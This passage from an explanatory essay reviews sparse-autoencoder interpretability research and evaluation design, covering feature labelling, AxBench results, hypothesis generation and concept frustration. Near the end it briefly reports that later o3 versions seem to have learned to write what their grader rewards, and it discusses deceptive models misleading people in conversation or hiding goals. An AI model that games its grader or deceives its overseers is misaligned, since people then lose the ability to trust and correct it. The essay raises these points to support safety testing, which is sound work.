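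Let x be the model's activations, z the features and x̂ the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. In one common version, training minimises

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity of the features, so it pushes most of them to zero, with a strength set by λ. Researchers train for sparse features because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A large collection of texts covers many subjects, but one sentence covers only a few, so features that are rarely active should be easier to match with single ideas.

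The features have no names at first, so researchers show a language model some texts that strongly activate a feature and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. The answer becomes the feature's name. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual check, in which a language model is given only the name and a new text, and predicts where in the text the feature will be active. The name's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

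A high score on this check may reflect the skill of the predicting model more than the quality of the name, as *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* points out. High scores can also be rare. When OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023, they applied it to the 307,200 ordinary units of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 names scored 0.8 or higher.

A feature is therefore a machine concept with a tentative label, in human terms, generated by another model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that almost perfectly separated Italian examples from others, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

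### Concepts chosen in advance

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained probes on autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B, and trained ordinary probes and four other standard classifiers on the model's original activations. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and tested it on another. They did this with and without the autoencoder probes among the options, to see whether those probes would help someone who already had the standard methods.

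The autoencoder was the best option in only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly lowered the average result. It also gave no consistent benefit when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, although the researchers had expected it to be more useful in those cases.

A feature can look like a human concept without matching it. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature apparently tracked the English words, while a person who knows both languages would apply the same concept to both.

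In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran two tests on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts from a public catalogue of named autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained it and misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense. The first test was to detect the texts that contained the concept. The second was steering, which means changing the model's activations as it writes so that its answer includes the concept.

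A model judge gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets zero. These were the average results for some of the methods:

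| Method | Detection (maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Du and colleagues used the difference between average activations to find their refusal directions. This method needs only a few dozen labelled examples of each kind, and it detected concepts far better than the autoencoder did. A classifier that counted words also detected them better than the autoencoder.

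The last two rows show that bad names were a large part of the detection problem. Using labelled examples to choose features raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. A suitable feature often existed, but the catalogue names led to a different one. Bad names can't explain the poor steering, because the features chosen with labelled examples steered no better.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the steering result. They labelled features by matching them with the tags people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering did nearly as well as a standard fine-tuning method from *AxBench*, though prompting still did better. The comparison is uneven because they kept only the best matches between features and tags and tuned the strength of steering for each one. Prompting also scored higher with their labels than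 with the catalogue's, so their concepts may have been easier. Still, the result suggests that *AxBench* understated what a well-chosen feature can do.

### Concepts that nobody had chosen

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used the tool for a different purpose. Suppose a researcher has thousands of headlines and the number of clicks each one received, and wants to know what attracts readers. The method has three steps:

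1. Convert each headline into a list of numbers with a language model, and train a sparse autoencoder on the lists.
2. Select the features that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe what distinguishes the headlines on which each selected feature is active.

This method can produce a description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", which gives the researcher the hypothesis that surprising headlines get more clicks. On artificial data with known answers, Movva and colleagues' method recovered those answers better than the alternatives did. On real data, its hypotheses predicted the outcomes better, and human raters found them more helpful.

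Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that such successes are compatible with the failures. They call a concept known if the researcher supplies it, as in detection and steering, and unknown if the method is meant to find it, as in hypothesis generation. They think sparse autoencoders are mainly useful for discovering unknown concepts.

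Researchers offer two explanations for the failures. The autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations, so a classifier that uses the originals has more information. And prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers have trained models to follow instructions.

An unreliable feature does less harm in discovery. Once a researcher suspects that surprise matters, people or a model can label the headlines for surprise, and the researcher can compare the clicks without the feature. If the feature had missed half of the surprising headlines, this comparison would still work, but a detector built on the feature would miss those headlines too. This is the most convincing part of the argument because it explains how the same faulty feature can fail one test and pass another.

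The division is less clear in practice. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's. A single autoencoder feature did this with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the AI texts in this collection more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. Nobody had specified this cue, so it counts as a discovery. But an ordinary probe for the same task was also most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million pieces of text, so a simpler method could have led them to the same conclusion. They concede that an ordinary probe combines everything into one direction, whereas an autoencoder can separate several cues.

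Discoveries about a model need more evidence than discoveries about headlines. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed the features' directions or activity at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 in a test of how well editing features changed a model's behaviour. They also built artificial data with known features, and three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) likewise found that some common measures barely distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

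So a feature with a clear name may not be used by the model itself. This hardly matters for the headlines, because the results can be checked against the clicks. It does matter for claims about the model, such as one by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) that Peng and colleagues count among the successes. A language model had written a line of verse ending in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before it began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model had planned the rhyme. The feature's name alone would have been weak evidence, but they also tested the explanation by intervening on the model's activations.

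### Unknown does not mean machine

Surprise is a familiar human concept. Peng and colleagues call it unknown only because the researcher didn't know beforehand that it was the answer to the question about clicks. Whether a concept is known depends on what the researcher could specify in advance, while whether it is human or machine depends on what fixes its value. The two distinctions give four combinations:

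| | Chosen in advance | Found by the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People fix the value | The text is about basketball | The headline expresses surprise |
| The model fixes the value | The model would refuse this request | A nameless feature that is active when the model gives high scores |

The successes with headlines are in the top right. They show that a sparse autoencoder can help people find which of their own concepts matters, but not that it can teach people a concept they lack. Showing that would require a concept from the bottom right and a test of whether a person had learned it.

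### Improvement and learning

Kim and colleagues designed their two evaluations for conversations in which a model helps a person to understand it, but both can be applied more widely. Let M(x) be a model's answer to the input x, and let M′ be the model after a change, such as a new prompt. In an improvement evaluation, people define the concept function f, and the change succeeds if

average of f(x, M′(x)) > average of f(x, M(x))

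while the model's other behaviour stays roughly the same. Without this condition, a developer could pass by replacing M with a better model. As an example of a useful change, Kim and colleagues imagine a model that tells a programmer it understands the code poorly and suggests adding documentation to its prompt. They deliberately leave open how to choose f and how to limit other changes, since both depend on the application.

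The steering test in *AxBench* is close to this design. Its concept score corresponds to f, and its scores for fluency and following instructions penalise damage to the rest of the answer.

In a learning evaluation, the model defines f. A person sees a new input x, and perhaps an answer y, and makes a prediction ĉ. The result is

share of new cases in which ĉ = f(x, y)

If nobody can query f, we can instead test whether the person does better at a task the concept should help with, as in the grandmaster study. The check on feature names is also a learning evaluation, but with a language model in place of the person.

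An invented example shows how the two evaluations can give different results for one quality score. A developer's model writes explanations for children and, with a separate prompt, rates explanations as "high" or "low". People accept 64 of 100 explanations it writes. A colleague correctly predicts the model's rating for 58 of 100 explanations. The developer then makes two separate attempts to improve these results. In the first, the colleague talks with the model about what it rates highly. In the second, the developer rewrites the prompt for writing explanations but doesn't change the rating prompt.

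| | Ratings the colleague predicts | Explanations people accept |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 58 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| After the conversation | 81 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| After the prompt change | 58 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

The colleague learned a lot from the conversation about what the model counts as a good explanation, but the conversation didn't help children. Changing the prompt gave people more explanations they could accept, without making the model's ratings any easier to understand. A developer who ran only one of the evaluations would conclude that one of these attempts was a waste of time.

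The rise from 58 to 81 is more certain than the rise from 64 to 75. If each figure comes from a separate sample of 100, the first rise is more than three times its standard error, while the second is only about 1.7 times, so it could be luck. The developer should test both writing prompts on a larger set of questions and check that the new explanations are still accurate.

The score of 81 may also greatly overstate how well the colleague can tell high ratings from low ones. If the model rates 80 of the 100 explanations as high, someone who always guesses "high" gets 80 right. The colleague could reach 81 by recognising 78 of the 80 high ratings and only 3 of the 20 low ones. Those success rates, 97.5% and 15%, average about 56%, compared with 50% for always guessing "high". A fairer test would use 50 explanations that the model rated high and 50 that it rated low, or report the two success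 rates separately.

### Passing for the wrong reason

An improvement doesn't have to come from understanding, an objection Kim and colleagues raise themselves. They accept that other methods may improve a model as much or more, but reply that being able to improve a system is concrete evidence of understanding it, and that a model's help can be added to any other method.

The reply is only partly right. A developer who tries fifty prompts and keeps the best one may raise acceptance to 75 without knowing why it worked. In *AxBench*'s steering test, prompting did better on average than every method that used the model's internals. For an explanation to count as evidence of understanding, the developer should be able to use it to predict a result before the test, such as which of two new prompts will do better. Blind trial and error with the same number of attempts would be a useful comparison.

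A person can also predict scores with a shortcut. The colleague may have learned only that the model rates long explanations highly. That would be true of these ratings, but it might not hold for other explanations, just as the "living room" feature failed in French. To check, the developer could include short explanations that the model rates highly and long ones that it rates poorly. If the colleague's predictions fall to chance on those, the colleague was relying mostly on length. The developer should also run the same test on a program that predicts "high" for every long explanation. If the program does as well as the colleague, the conversation has taught the colleague little.

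The model may also be a poor teacher. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to explain the rules of their grammar. A model's description of its ratings could emphasize accuracy when the ratings mostly follow length. A learning evaluation guards against this because its answer key is the model's actual ratings of new explanations, not the model's description of them.

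### Models standing in for people

People differ in what they already know and how they like to learn. In a conversation they also affect the method itself, since the model's next explanation depends on what the person just said. Two colleagues could therefore have very different conversations with the same model, and one result of 81 would be little help in predicting what a third would learn. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that studies with people are expensive and hard to repeat. They recommend using language models as stand-ins to get a quick and cheap signal during development, while keeping people as the final goal.

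A stand-in already has its own concepts. If it resembles the model that gives the ratings, it may predict 81 of them correctly before any conversation because it would give similar ratings itself. Testing it before and after the conversation would reveal this, but would not show what a person could learn. The plug-in test for Gemma's new words had a similar weakness, since a description could pass if it worked on a model, even if it didn't help a person reading it.

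Using a model as a stand-in for people is riskier in an improvement evaluation. If a model decides which explanations "people" would accept, the key is no longer a human concept, and the rise from 64 to 75 would mean that one model had moved closer to another model's standard. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that were on the right topic, but the judge in *AxBench* had given them zero on whether they included the concept. In a trial, Danish students also tended to be more generous than the judge on some of the scores, though the trial was too small to establish a bias.

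As a compromise that takes less human work, developers could have people judge a random sample of the cases and use the stand-in for the rest only if it agrees closely with people on that sample. They would have to repeat this check after a large change to the model, because the stand-in may not agree with people about the changed model's answers.

### Whose standard the model follows

Kim and colleagues advise researchers to choose the evaluation that is more useful for their purposes. For a safety question, that may be one they haven't thought of. If a model has learned to write what its grader would reward, as later versions of o3 seem to have done to some extent, it would still do well in an improvement evaluation where the grader and people agree about 95 of 100 test explanations. A colleague might also predict the model's ratings well by assuming that it had learned to write what people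 want.

The developer couldn't learn from either result what happens in the other five cases, which may be the dangerous ones. A search for unknown concepts could help. The developer could look for features that predict the model's high ratings but not people's acceptance, and then write new test cases around them. The features would only have to suggest good tests, so this use fits the strengths Peng and colleagues describe.

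Kim and colleagues don't recommend relying on conversation when a model might be deceptive, since the model could mislead the person or leave something out. They think methods that inspect the model's internals are better suited to high-stakes uses, such as looking for hidden goals. They also propose combining the two, though they report no experiment. Researchers would question a model while altering its internals, and a deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with effects the researchers can observe.

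### Concept frustration

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) try to measure the mismatch between human and machine concepts directly. They look for signs that a set of human concepts is missing something a model uses. They give the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. The two concepts then seem to contradict each other, and the traveller needs a third, depth, to make sense of them.

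The measure compares two human concepts, r and l, with a machine direction j from a sparse autoencoder. Let Z be the similarity between the two human concepts inside a model trained to use them, and let S be the similarity of each to the machine direction. All similarities run from −1 to 1. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z between r and l) ≠ sign(S between r and j × S between l and j)

For example, suppose the two human concepts oppose each other, with a similarity of −0.5, but have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the machine direction. The product of 0.8 and 0.6 is +0.48, which conflicts in sign with −0.5. The frustration is 0.48, or more if another machine direction conflicts more strongly. The researchers weight all the similarities by how much each direction affects the prediction in a particular task, because conflicts irrelevant to the task don't matter.

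They tested this on sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and on photographs of gulls and terns. For sarcasm, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was sentiment intensity. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts fell when the researchers added the missing concept to the model. Without the weighting, the measure showed no difference.

The evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and it came from ten overlapping splits of the same data. The researchers also picked concepts they already knew would conflict, so they showed that the measure responds to a gap they had created, but not that it can find an unsuspected one. The measure also has the problems of the sparse autoencoders it relies on. It always takes the strongest conflict, so adding directions can raise the result but never lower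 it, even if some of them are meaningless. Repeating the test with Korznikov and colleagues' random features would show how much frustration appears by chance.

People had annotated the birds' features, but the sentiment concepts used as the human side of the comparison came from another language model's classifications. The sarcasm test therefore compared one model's concepts with another's.

For a quality score, the developer could use people's ratings of brevity and thoroughness as the known concepts. People may expect these to conflict, but the model may have a direction that favours both, perhaps one for well-organised explanations. High frustration would suggest that the list of criteria is incomplete. The developer would still have to find out what the direction means, then ask people whether they want the model to reward it.
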